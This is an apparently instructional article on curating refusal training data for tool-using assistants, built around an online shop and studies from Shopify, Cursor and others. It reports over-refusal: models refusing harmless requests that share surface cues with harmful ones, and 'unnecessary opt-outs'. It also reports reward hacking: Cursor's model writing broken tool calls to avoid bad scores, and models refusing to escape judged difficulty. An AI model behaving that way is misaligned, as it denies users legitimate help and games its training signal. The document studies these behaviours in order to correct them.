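Complaints are also a poor guide to refusals in general. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations, and were about as common after negative feedback as after positive feedback or none. The public release of WildChat omits conversations flagged by moderation software, including some refusals, so *RAW* (2026), which measures how users react to refusals, used a restricted version. Most of the variation between refusing and complying occurs in the flagged conversations, so a developer who trains on the public version probably sees fewer safety refusals than the service produced.

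Selecting logs by positive feedback can also remove good clarifying questions. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave the thumbs-up to the final answer instead of the clarifying question. Models trained to predict a thumbs-up then favoured long answers over clarifying questions. If the shop kept only conversations that customers rated well, it might lose many cases where the assistant correctly asked for an order number.

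### Personal data and permission

Customers' messages contain names, addresses and order numbers. Nie and colleagues used both rules and models to check for identifying details before giving the data to annotators or training on it. Shukla and colleagues had to remove personal information to comply with company policy and privacy laws in Europe and California. Company policy also restricted them from storing complete pairs of queries and responses, which limited how well they could analyse errors.

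In tool-use data, replacements must be consistent. If the shop's software replaces the order number 48213 with 70562 in the customer's message, it must make the same change in the logged call and in the tool's result. Otherwise the example trains the model to look up a number the customer never gave.

De-identifying the data does not by itself settle whether the shop may use it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a lawful basis for processing personal data, such as the user's consent. The shop should decide which basis applies, and tell customers how it will use their conversations, before it starts collecting them for training.

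### Opposite labels for similar requests

To teach the segmentation model to refuse, Shopify worked with Toloka on a balanced set of roughly 600 standard queries and 602 refusals. The engineers added this set to the production data and fine-tuned on both. Similar and sometimes identical requests had opposite labels in the two sources. Shopify says this training led to "limited improvement" and that the conflicting labels made the results less stable.

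The SFT loss explains what a model learns from such a conflict. Suppose the same input appears $n_A$ times with an answer and $n_R$ times with a refusal, and let $p$ be the probability that the model refuses. Treating the choice as a single decision, its contribution to the loss is

$$
-n_R \log p - n_A \log(1-p),
$$

which is smallest when $p = n_R/(n_A+n_R)$. If 20 logged examples answer a request and one annotated example refuses it, the best fit is to refuse about 5% of the time. The user then gets a refusal or a made-up answer partly by chance. Giving the refusals more weight, which a later section covers, would change the percentage but leave the contradiction in place.

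Two examples with conflicting labels can both be correct. If the shop adds an `update_address` tool in June, a May example that refuses an address change and a July example that makes one are both right. A developer should compare the whole input, including the tool list and system prompt, before treating two examples as contradictory. If the training format leaves out the tool list, the model can't tell the two cases apart, and the labels really do conflict.

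### How Shopify relabelled its logs

Shopify could not reconcile the labels by hand at that scale, so it used Toloka's annotations to calibrate four language models as judges. The prompt for each judge included representative queries from the set with their correct labels. With these examples, the judges relied more on what annotators had marked as impossible and less on their own assumptions about what data Shopify stores. The engineers then ran the judges over the whole training set.

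The judges sorted queries into four categories, which Shopify made mutually exclusive because overlapping categories cause judges to disagree. The examples below apply them to the online shop:

| Category | What should happen | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable with more context | The system fetches the missing information and tries again | "Has that order shipped?", when the number is in an earlier message that the model didn't receive |
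| Missing capability | The model refuses | "Change the delivery address on order 48213" |
| Wrong skill | The system passes the request to a different model | A question about returns, sent to a model that only handles orders |
| Ambiguous | The model asks the user | "Where is my order?" |

The whole assistant should refuse only when it lacks the capability a request needs. The segmentation model should refuse a request meant for a different skill, but Sidekick's planner, which divides up the merchant's request, can send that part to another model. The right label therefore depends on which part of the system the example will train. None of the categories covers safety refusals, and Shopify's results don't show how the method would work for them.

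Shopify's pipeline first separates out ambiguous requests. Requests the model cannot solve become refusal examples. For the rest, the pipeline checks the original production label and either keeps or replaces it.

Shopify changed a label only if all four judges agreed on both the decision and the reasoning. It preferred missing a valid refusal to marking a legitimate request for refusal. It says in one place that cases of disagreement were filtered out and in another that a person should decide them, so a developer who copies the method needs to choose one explicitly. Leaving the old label in place whenever the judges disagree would keep some of the false successes that caused the problem.

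### Checking the judges with Cohen's kappa

Shopify reports that the judges agreed with the annotated set nearly 90% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.75 for each. Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$
\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}
$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each labeller assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as they actually did. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark for detecting false claims, cites the usual convention that values from 0.6 to 0.8 are "substantial".

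Shopify's two figures are consistent with each other. About half the annotated examples were refusals, so if the label is whether to refuse, $p_e$ is about 0.5, and 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. On ordinary traffic, the same 90% agreement can give a kappa below zero. Suppose 5% of requests need a refusal, and a judge marks an entirely different 5% for refusal. It agrees with the correct labels on 90% of requests, but its kappa is about −0.05. A developer should therefore measure kappa on a random sample of the logs as well as on a balanced set, and leave out any examples that appear in the judges' prompts.

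How well people agree with each other limits how well a judge can agree with them. *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes how Shopify raised its judges' kappa from 0.02 to 0.61 by revising their prompts, while kappa between human annotators was 0.69. Shopify's later guide recommends having two product experts separately label 25 random conversations, and rewriting the instructions if kappa is as low as 0.2. A sample of 25 is enough to detect bad instructions but too small to approve a judge, because with 80% agreement and evenly split labels, kappa would be 0.6 with a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.3.

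### How much the relabelling helped

Shopify reports that its production segmentation model, which was trained without refusal examples, scored 0.619. It reports 0.762 for the version trained on the direct merge and 0.798 for the version trained on the relabelled data.

Shopify's reported gain of 28.9% compares 0.798 with 0.619, but that includes the effect of having any refusal examples at all. Shopify calls the comparison between 0.762 and 0.798 cleaner, because both models began from the same starting point and differed in how the engineers combined the data. By that comparison, curation accounts for 3.6 of the 17.9 points gained. The remaining 14.3 points are hard to reconcile with the "limited improvement" that Shopify attributes to the merge. The shared starting point may already have been able to refuse, since Shopify describes it as "refusal-aware".

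Shopify doesn't give the size of its test, so readers can't tell whether the gain of 3.6 points exceeds random variation. If the two models were tested on separate samples, each sample would need about 1,000 requests for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Testing both models on the same requests, as developers normally do, would usually require fewer.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of the curation helped. The judges removed contradictions, but they also turned some production queries into new refusal examples, so the relabelled data may simply have contained more refusals. Shopify doesn't compare four judges with one, or unanimity with a majority vote. A smaller company could reasonably start with one well-tested judge and have people check its proposed label changes.

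### When all the judges are wrong

Unanimous agreement is strong evidence only if the judges make different mistakes. Four independent judges that are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no label would all be wrong on one request in 10,000. If they always made the same mistakes, they would all be wrong on one in ten, and the unanimity rule would catch none of the errors.

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian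 Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models on whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}.
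$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, four judges would provide about as much as 1.8. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were right on 290 of those (90.9%) and wrong on the other 29. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so unanimous errors may be rarer for clear-cut refusals. Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than a majority vote over all the items, which was right 72% of the time.

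Shopify's judges saw examples from the same annotated set, so an error in that set could have misled all four. Judges can also make the same mistake about the product. For example, if other shops' order tools return the courier's phone number, all four might mark a request for that number as answerable even though `lookup_order` doesn't return it. They may also share errors with the model that wrote the logged response. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate less accurate models because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer.

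Adding judges does little to fix this. Giving the judges the tool definitions and the list of stored fields should help more, as should running a query to see what it returns. People should also label a random sample of the unanimous cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. If they label 200 cases and find no errors, the true error rate among unanimous cases is probably below 1.5%.

### Hard cases lost to unanimity

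Requiring unanimity also discards data. Four independent judges that are each 90% accurate would all agree on only about 66% of requests. Frequent disagreement can therefore mean that the judges are independent, while rare disagreement can mean that they are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

The discarded examples are unlikely to be typical. *MUCH* removed samples that contained ambiguous claims, and agreement between its human annotators rose from a kappa of 0.797 to 0.922. The removed samples averaged 5.3 claims each, compared with 4.3 in those that remained. In the shop's logs, the discarded examples would probably be near-misses, where the right response depends on exactly what a tool does, and messages with two requests. The model most needs clear examples of these cases.

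Unanimous labels may matter more in test data than in training data. Nie and colleagues had three people compare each pair of chat responses, then trained models to predict the preferred response. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, one type of model scored 72.9% after training on unanimous labels only, and 72.5% after training on one randomly chosen label per pair. The untrained model scored 67.1%. When the test itself used randomly chosen labels, the trained models barely beat the untrained one, because noise in the labels hid the improvement. They caution that their labels concerned how engaging a response was, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Whether a tool can change an address is a factual question, so the shop has more reason to want agreement in its training data too.

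A less wasteful rule is to accept unanimous labels, subject to spot checks, and have people review some of the disagreements, starting with those that involve tools. People may need to assign some labels from the start, including those for evidence refusals, which depend on judging whether the available documents contain enough information to answer. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system in which a language model filtered out 34.5% of the examples before they reached the model that writes replies. The developers did not let the filtering model decide when the company's documents lacked the information for an answer, because that required knowledge of how the business operates.

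### Retraining on the model's own refusals

After the Flow agent caught up, Shopify scheduled weekly retraining for it. The system collects production conversations in which merchants activated the workflow, and the judge scores them. The system adds high-scoring conversations to the training data and holds low-scoring ones for review. The engineers use the workflow tags to see where the model is weak, then retrain and deploy it.

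This selection can bring back the problem from the segmentation project. A merchant cannot activate a workflow that the agent correctly declined to build, so correct refusals never enter the training data this way. The shop would have the same problem if it kept only conversations that ended in a successful lookup.

A different selection rule can increase refusals instead. Take a kind of request that the model should fulfil but wrongly refuses a share $f$ of the time. Let $a$ be the share of those refusals that get into the next training set, and $b$ the share of fulfilled requests that do. If the next model reproduces the proportions in its training data, its rate $f'$ satisfies

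$$
\frac{f'}{1-f'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{f}{1-f}.
$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the wrong refusals, because they are polite and contain no visible errors, but only 60% of the fulfilled requests, because it finds small faults in the rest. The odds of a wrong refusal then grow by half each round, so a rate of 5% rises to 21% after four rounds. Data from other sources would slow the growth. A judge can therefore be right most of the time and still make the model worse, if it is more lenient towards refusals than towards answers.

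Several deployed systems have developed habits like this, mostly under reinforcement learning. When Shopify used its judges' scores as the reward, the model learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks. The engineers had to update the judges to recognise this. Toloka later named "unnecessary opt-outs" as one of two main causes of poor results in segmentation and analytics. In one case, the agent had just broken down transactions by both location and payment type, but it refused to extend the same view and asked the merchant to choose one of the two. Toloka's account doesn't establish whether the earlier refusal training contributed.

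*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two similar cases at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to write a broken call whenever it was likely to fail a task, because that spared it a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. A model trained on the shop's logs could learn a milder version of the first behaviour if the shop's developers discarded every failed call.

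Earlier turns of a conversation can also reinforce a habit. Nie and colleagues hid emojis from the model that scored responses, so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the model being trained copied the style of the conversation so far. Refusals may spread in a similar way if the logs contain conversations in which the assistant has already refused several times.

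Developers can reverse these problems if they measure them. Throughout development, Nie and colleagues asked annotators whether each response was a false refusal. On internal test conversations, the false refusal rate rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions and had fallen to about 20% by the fifteenth. On user traffic, it fell from over 20% to under 5%.

A model can even learn from logs when to hold back, provided the reward for doing so is explicit. Cursor's Tab model suggests code as a programmer types. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate their method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Like the refusal costs discussed earlier, these values set a threshold, so that showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Using a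 more complicated version of this reward, they trained a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

However, a log of a refusal doesn't show whether an attempt would have succeeded. To find out, the shop can take a random sample of refused requests each week and have a person, or a stronger model with the same tools, try to fulfil them in a test copy of the system. Requests that can be fulfilled should go back into the training data with the correct tool call. The developer should also keep a fixed set of human-labelled tests separate from this process, so that it can still detect a rise in wrong refusals if the judges change.

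## Writing synthetic refusals and matching cases to answer

Production logs contain few correct refusals, so developers usually have to write them or have a model generate them. But if every training example about a former partner's parcel ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever a customer mentions a partner. Developers usually prevent this by pairing each request the model should refuse with a very similar one it should fulfil.

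### The procedure, with a worked example

The developer starts by describing the feature that should trigger a refusal, precisely enough that two people would agree on which requests have it. "Questions about other people's orders" is too broad for the shop, because customers send gifts and take in parcels for relatives. A better description is "the customer wants to use delivery information to reach someone who doesn't want contact". Everything else about the request, including the words "partner" and "door", should vary freely.

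López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, faced a similar problem in politics. They wanted a model to refuse requests for propaganda and targeted persuasion but answer factual questions about the same people and policies. They generated the requests to refuse by having a model divide the topic into subtopics, then into specific points, and write requests in the voices of 38 personas. They also set a target length for each request, because a generator tends to write short prompts without one. The shop could similarly vary the customer's tone and spelling, and whether the purpose appears in the first message or the third.

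The next step is to generate the counterparts. López-Ávila and colleagues turned each harmful request into two new ones on the same subject, one asking for persuasion or incitement and the other for facts or an explanation. They asked for a clear case 40% of the time, a borderline case 40% of the time and a mixed one otherwise. For the shop, a single request to refuse might need several counterparts:

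| Request | Response to train on | Shortcut it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| A customer gives a former partner's order number and wants to be at the door when the parcel comes, though the partner has cut off contact | A refusal, with no tool call | |
| "My ex asked me to take in order 48213 for our son. When will it come?" | A call to `lookup_order` | Refusing at any mention of a former partner |
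| "Order 48213 is mine and I want to be at the door for it. When will it come?" | A call to `lookup_order` | Refusing when the customer wants to be at the door |
| "Mum's in hospital and I'm collecting her parcels. When will order 48213 come?" | A call to `lookup_order` | Refusing any question about someone else's order |

The near-miss examples in When2Call serve the same purpose for missing tools. Training cannot teach a model to detect when a customer lies about whose parcel it is, so the software behind `lookup_order` should also check whether the customer is allowed to see the order.

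The developer then needs a response for each request, which the model being trained can write itself. López-Ávila and colleagues added an instruction to refuse when they generated refusals, and gave no such instruction for harmless requests. They also found that a model's own answers can work better than another model's. They first trained Qwen3-8B with general harmless examples whose answers came from another model, then replaced those answers with Qwen's own, after checking that none were refusals. Over-refusal on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts with dangerous-sounding words or topics, fell from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another. The rate of unsafe responses rose modestly. Because they changed the source of the answers and added the check at the same time, the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

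Both the refusals and the matching cases to answer need two checks: whether the request has or lacks the chosen feature as intended, and whether the response is right. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard, a model that classifies whether requests are harmful and whether responses are refusals. Of 12,175 prompts generated to sound dangerous but be harmless, only 157 failed the request check and 63 the response check. Refusals were much harder to obtain. With one attempt at each harmful prompt, the model writing the responses produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 of 40,293 (19.9%).

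Discarding those prompts would remove the requests the model is most inclined to fulfil, which are probably the ones it most needs to see refused. Retrying with stronger instructions cut the failures to 79. Attaching a generic refusal from another example takes less effort, but this works only for refusals, because an answer depends on the question. WildGuard can't detect whether a lookup used the right order number, so the shop also has to check the calls in the harmless examples.

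The last step is to remove duplicates. López-Ávila and colleagues rejected a new prompt if its text was more than about 86% similar to an earlier one on the same point. The shop should apply such a rule only to requests with the same label, because the two requests in a pair have different labels but are supposed to be nearly identical. But any training request that closely resembles a test item should be removed, whatever its label, along with its counterparts. It is simplest to assign each family of requests, such as the four in the table, to either training or testing before generating variants.

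### How a model learns the wrong feature

Suppose 100 training requests mention a former partner and all are refused. A model could fit these examples by refusing when the purpose is harmful, or by refusing whenever the phrase "former partner" appears. Both rules give the same SFT loss, so training on these examples doesn't favour the intended one.

If we then add 100 requests that contain the same phrase but that the model should fulfil, a model that relies on the phrase alone faces contradictory labels, as in Shopify's merged data. It can do no better than refuse half the time, which gives a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per decision. A model that uses the request's purpose can bring the loss close to zero, so training now favours the right rule. Adding 20,000 examples about recipes and arithmetic would not have this effect, because none of them mentions a former partner and the phrase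 would still predict a refusal perfectly.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call such harmless cues refusal triggers. In one of their examples, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the harmless phrases "create a video" and "Can you help me". They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request to keep only those. If GPT-4o then refused the rewritten request, they tried again.

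They tested the rewritten requests on a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little. It refused 3.6% of them before training and all of them after SFT on refusals alone. This is weak evidence for triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. A second test, with 80% of the loss weight on harmless examples, was more informative. The model refused 71% of the rewritten requests but only 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped several details. It refused harmless requests more often the closer they were to harmful training examples.

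Kim and Kim (2026) showed in *Refuse without Refusal* that a single word can trigger refusals. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on responses to 256 harmful requests. Most of the responses only explained why the request was harmful, but about 51 of them, all to requests containing one chosen word, also opened with a stock refusal. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% when no response had a stock refusal. For "drug" the figures were 70% and 80%, and the answer rate also fell for "kill", "steal" and "money". Each drop is imprecise because there were only 50 test requests per word. The "money" result is also hard to interpret, because the answer rate for those requests fell from 60% to 42% even when the stock refusal was attached to a different word.

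### 248 matched examples against 22,000 general ones

If triggers cause over-refusal, harmless examples that contain the triggers should reduce it more than ordinary ones do. Xue and colleagues compared the two. They trained models on the same harmful requests and refusals, together with either about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, or 248 harmless examples made from the harmful requests themselves. These are the averages over their five harmless and three harmful benchmarks, in per cent:

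| Model | Training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 6.5 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3 | Refusals and 22,000 general examples | 89.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 | Refusals and 248 matched examples | 28.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 3.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | Refusals and 22,000 general examples | 67.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | Refusals and 248 matched examples | 28.5 | 3.2 |

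The matched examples did far better, with a small loss in safety, but they did not remove the problem. According to the paper, refusals fell below their level before training, but its own figures show them at more than four times that level.

The general data also performed suspiciously badly. After training on 22,000 ordinary instructions, the Llama model refused 96% of grade-school maths problems. Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on a similar mix of 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and it refused only 21% of XSTest's prompts, which are written to provoke over-refusal. The balance between the two losses probably explains much of the difference, so a better-tuned general mix would have narrowed the gap.

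Lu and colleagues also gained less from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They added XSTest's 250 safe prompts, with answers, to the SFT data. On OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, the share of prompts answered rose from 34% to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B, stayed at 59% for Llama 3 and fell from 72% to 69% for a smaller Qwen model. Even on the XSTest prompts they had trained on, the models answered only 74% to 84%.

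The result may be weaker because the look-alikes made up only about 1% of the training data and came from a different source than the harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues made their harmless examples match less closely by dropping one detail from each, refusals on a set of ordinary chat requests rose from 21% to 55%, and dropping more details raised them to 60%. For the shop, this favours writing each harmless counterpart from its own refusal over collecting harmless requests that sound risky.

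A developer can also train the model to represent harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes differently before teaching any refusals. Lu and colleagues found that the model's representations of the two groups stayed very similar throughout ordinary SFT. They therefore added a stage of contrastive training before the same SFT, to push these representations apart at a middle layer. The share of OR-Bench prompts answered rose from 34% to 71% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 85% for Llama 3, with little loss of safety. However, Llama 3 lost five or six points on two question-answering benchmarks. The extra stage also needs custom training code, so it is easier to try better counterparts first.

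### What pairs change near the boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues tested pairs more directly. Training Qwen3-8B on refusals alone raised its refusal of political persuasion requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, but also raised its over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 74%. Adding general harmless examples reduced the over-refusal. To measure what pairs would add, they included 5,000 harmless counterparts with verified answers in a mix of about 40,000 refusals and 5,000 general harmless examples, then tested the models on 1,539 new pairs.

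Adding the counterparts cut over-refusal on the harmless halves by 48.3 points for Qwen3-8B, from 53% to 5%, and by 53.3 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from 82% to 29%. Refusal recall on the harmful halves fell by 2.9 and 4.4 points, respectively. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the counterparts therefore prevented about 17 wrong refusals for each correct refusal lost in the Qwen3 model, and about 12 in the DeepSeek model. By the rule used earlier to weigh the two errors, they are worth adding unless a missed refusal is more than about 17 times as bad as a wrong one for the first model, or 12 times for the second. In most products, harmless requests near the boundary will outnumber harmful ones, which strengthens the case for adding counterparts.

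The improvement in over-refusal is much larger than chance variation. When the researchers repeated three Qwen recipes with a different random seed, over-refusal on the pairs changed by at most 6.5 points. Recall changed by up to 3.1 points, so the 2.9-point loss could be noise, though recall also fell in the second model and in a separate comparison. The evidence is weaker because WildGuard both selected the training responses and scored the tests, and because the researchers had not finished checking for near-duplicates between the training and test prompts.

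Their harmless examples also did not use ordinary SFT. For each token position in a harmless example, they penalised the difference between the original model's probabilities $p_0$ and the trained model's probabilities $p_\theta$:

$$
\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v p_0(v) \log \frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)},
$$

where $v$ runs over every possible next token. The penalty is zero when the two models agree. It keeps the original model's behaviour on harmless requests, so it suits cases that the model already handles well, such as ordinary order lookups. It cannot teach a response that the original model would have got wrong, and ordinary SFT on the same pairs might give a different result.

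Pairs about politics also did not teach either model that other dangerous-sounding requests were safe. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13% for Qwen and rose from 18% to 19% for the other model. To reduce it, the researchers needed a separate set of harmless prompts covering 18 types, such as figures of speech, historical questions and words with two meanings. Counterparts about former partners' parcels are therefore unlikely to stop the shop's assistant from refusing a question about the blades in a food processor. If the shop also trains its assistant to refuse questions about weapons, those refusals need their own counterparts.

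### Wording the refusal

The text of the refusal matters as well as the choice of requests. Kim and Kim divided each safety refusal into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a reason that explains what is harmful about the request. They trained four base models, which had no earlier instruction training, on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. The safety examples contained the statement, the reason or both. They then repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples. This is the percentage of harmless look-alikes that Llama-3.1-8B answered:

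| Training response | 256 safety examples | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 46 | 32 | 25 | 18 |
| Reason only | 65 | 71 | 67 | 66 |
| Statement, then reason | 40 | 37 | 36 | 34 |

Training on reasons alone gave the fewest wrong refusals in all four models at every size. More examples made the statement-only models much worse. Llama's reason-only results hardly changed, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 71% to 56%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of safety examples from the effect of their share of the mix, because the general data apparently stayed at 1,024 examples.

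Further tests suggest that repeating the same opening causes much of the problem. Moving the statement from the beginning of the response to the end raised Llama's figure from 40% to 56%, and rotating among 15 different statements raised it to 55%. Starting every reason with the harmless phrase "Thank you for asking!" lowered the figure from 65% to 45%. One-sentence reasons did slightly better than the full version, at 69%, so length was not the cause. When the response to every harmful request opens with the same words, the model can learn to predict them from surface cues without working out what is wrong with the request.

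Llama answered 75% of the look-alikes when the reasons named the requested action, and 63% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior" or similar.

Reasons alone carried a small safety risk. With 256 safety examples, the reason-only models complied with 3% to 6% of requests in MaliciousInstruct, one of two sets of harmful requests, while models trained on the statement and reason together complied with 0% to 3%. When GPT-5.1 judged the same responses, the reason-only figures were 2% or less. But with 512 examples, two of the four reason-only models complied with 11% and 12% of MaliciousInstruct requests.

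A customer who asks to change an address needs to know that it has not changed, so the shop can't leave out every statement that it is refusing. In a capability refusal, the reason can convey most of this, as in "Only our support team can change an order once it's placed, so order 48213 is still going to the old address." This reply puts the reason first, names the requested action and gives the outcome. Kim and Kim tested only safety refusals, so the shop should compare this wording with a conventional apology on its own test pairs. It shouldn't score the results by searching for words like "sorry", because that would miss refusals written this way.

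### Refusal demonstrations in the prompt

A developer can also show a model how to refuse without any training, by placing example requests and responses in the prompt. Kim and Kim tested this on three base models with a few general demonstrations and a few safety ones, varying only the wording of the safety responses. Llama-3.1-8B answered 61% of harmless look-alikes after seeing statements alone, 59% after statements with reasons, and 83% after reasons alone. Mistral-7B answered 52%, 47% and 70%, respectively. When given one of the look-alikes, a question about how to kill a Python process, the model refused if the safety demonstrations contained statements and answered if they contained only reasons.

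The reason-only demonstrations reduced safety only slightly, with the three models complying with 0% to 6% of one set of harmful requests and 4% to 7% of the other. Demonstrations are also easy to change, so a developer could use them to compare several wordings before generating thousands of training examples. The rankings of wordings in the prompt and after fine-tuning agreed on the main result, that reasons alone did best. However, demonstrations take up space in every request, and these tests did not involve tools.

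### Do refusals learned in chat carry over to tools?

Most published safety examples are plain conversations, with a harmful question and a written refusal. The shop's assistant always has tools in its prompt, and this alone makes models refuse less. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful requests under different conditions. The average refusal rates were:

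| Condition | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 92% |
| A system prompt that encourages tool use, but no tools | 94% |
| Tools shown, with an instruction to reply in words | 69% |
| Tools shown, with an instruction to call them | 53% |

The system prompt for the third condition also told the model to call a tool, which conflicted with the instruction to reply in words. With that conflict removed, the average was 77%, still well below ordinary chat. The drop varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B went from 94% in chat to 10% when told to call the tools, while Gemma-4-12B went from 94% to 78%. The true drop may be larger, because with tools present the researchers counted only calls to the relevant functions as compliance, so a harmful answer in prose would have counted as a refusal.

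Rodríguez and colleagues could tell from the models' internal activations whether a request was harmful, with or without tools. But when tools were present, the signal had to be considerably stronger before the models refused.

Refusal also depends on when in a session the request comes. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave seven tool-using models 400 harmful requests, either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. All seven were least safe at the start. Llama-3.1-8B avoided harmful actions on 6% of the requests at the start, 39% after one ordinary task and 58% after 20. The strongest model, a version of Gemma 4, rose from 83% to 92%. The ordinary tasks had no safety content. Replacing the model's replies with random text preserved most of the improvement, so the effect came mainly from the user's requests. The shop therefore needs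 to test harmful requests both as the first message and later in a session.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether training on written refusals changes tool calls. They fine-tuned seven models on 80 harmful requests with short refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool definitions, calls or results. They then gave each model a tool that fetches a web page, and asked it either to use a given page for one of 296 new harmful purposes or to summarise the same page. The table shows how often each model called the tool, in per cent:

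| Model | Harmful requests, before training | Harmful requests, after training | Harmless requests, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 | 50.7 | 99.0 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5 | 29.7 | 94.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9 | 28.4 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 | 28.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Before training, every model called the tool on at least 95% of the harmless requests. After training, refusals carried over cleanly in three of the seven models, and even those three still made the call for 28% to 51% of harmful requests. Llama-3.2-3B lost about a fifth of its harmless calls, Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool, and Qwen produced repeated tool-call tokens. Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe and one random seed, and a gentler recipe might have avoided some of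 these failures. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't assume refusals will transfer.

Counting tool calls is also an incomplete measure of safety. Before training, Mistral-7B rarely called the tool for harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer without calling it on 59.5% of them. When the seven models did call the tool for a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. This may do little damage with a read-only tool, but a model that called `update_address` while refusing in words would already have changed the order. The shop's tests should therefore check both the text and the calls.

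Warnings are not enough to replace training. Nawal and colleagues added a safety warning to the system prompt and a restriction to the tool's description. Across six models, the average rate of tool calls for harmful requests fell only from 57% to 43%, and in one model it rose slightly.

It is safest to write safety refusals in the live system's format, with the tool definitions in the prompt and no tool call in the response. Some should come at the start of a conversation and others after several ordinary lookups. Each refusal should have a matching example with the same tools and a similar history where the right response is a tool call. Otherwise, the model could learn to treat the tool list itself as a reason to refuse.

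## Adding refusals without losing tool calls

A training example of a capability refusal pairs a list of tools with a reply that calls none of them. Too many of these examples can make a model stop calling tools that fit the request. With too few, the model tends to call tools that don't fit, because nearly every tool list in its training data came before a call. Ross and colleagues trained models on refusals and measured both errors, as did Kovalenko and Redchych. In both studies, adding refusal examples could reduce the number of correct calls, but the results differ on whether training against bad responses helps.

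### Making requests that no tool can meet

Developers usually start from a request whose correct call they know and change one thing, so that the call is no longer right. The shop could do this in five ways:

| What the developer changes | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the tool that the request needs | "Where is order 48213?", with only `search_documents` | Refusal |
| Removes a parameter from the tool | "Where was order 48213 on Tuesday?", with a lookup tool that no longer accepts a date | Refusal |
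| Removes a detail from the request | "Where is my order?" | Follow-up question |
| Replaces the request with a related one | "Change the delivery address on order 48213" | Refusal |
| Replaces the tool with a related one | "Where is order 48213?", with only a tool that lists past invoices | Refusal |

In *APIGen*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) made 8,000 such examples by randomly removing tools or parameters from a synthetic set of function calls. They replaced the original call with an empty one or a short explanation. In one example, the user wants the weather in Palo Alto on a particular date, but the tool accepts only a city. Random removal can produce wrong labels, since a search tool can still do most of its job without the parameter that limits the number of results. Developers who use this method should check that each removal makes the request impossible to fulfil.

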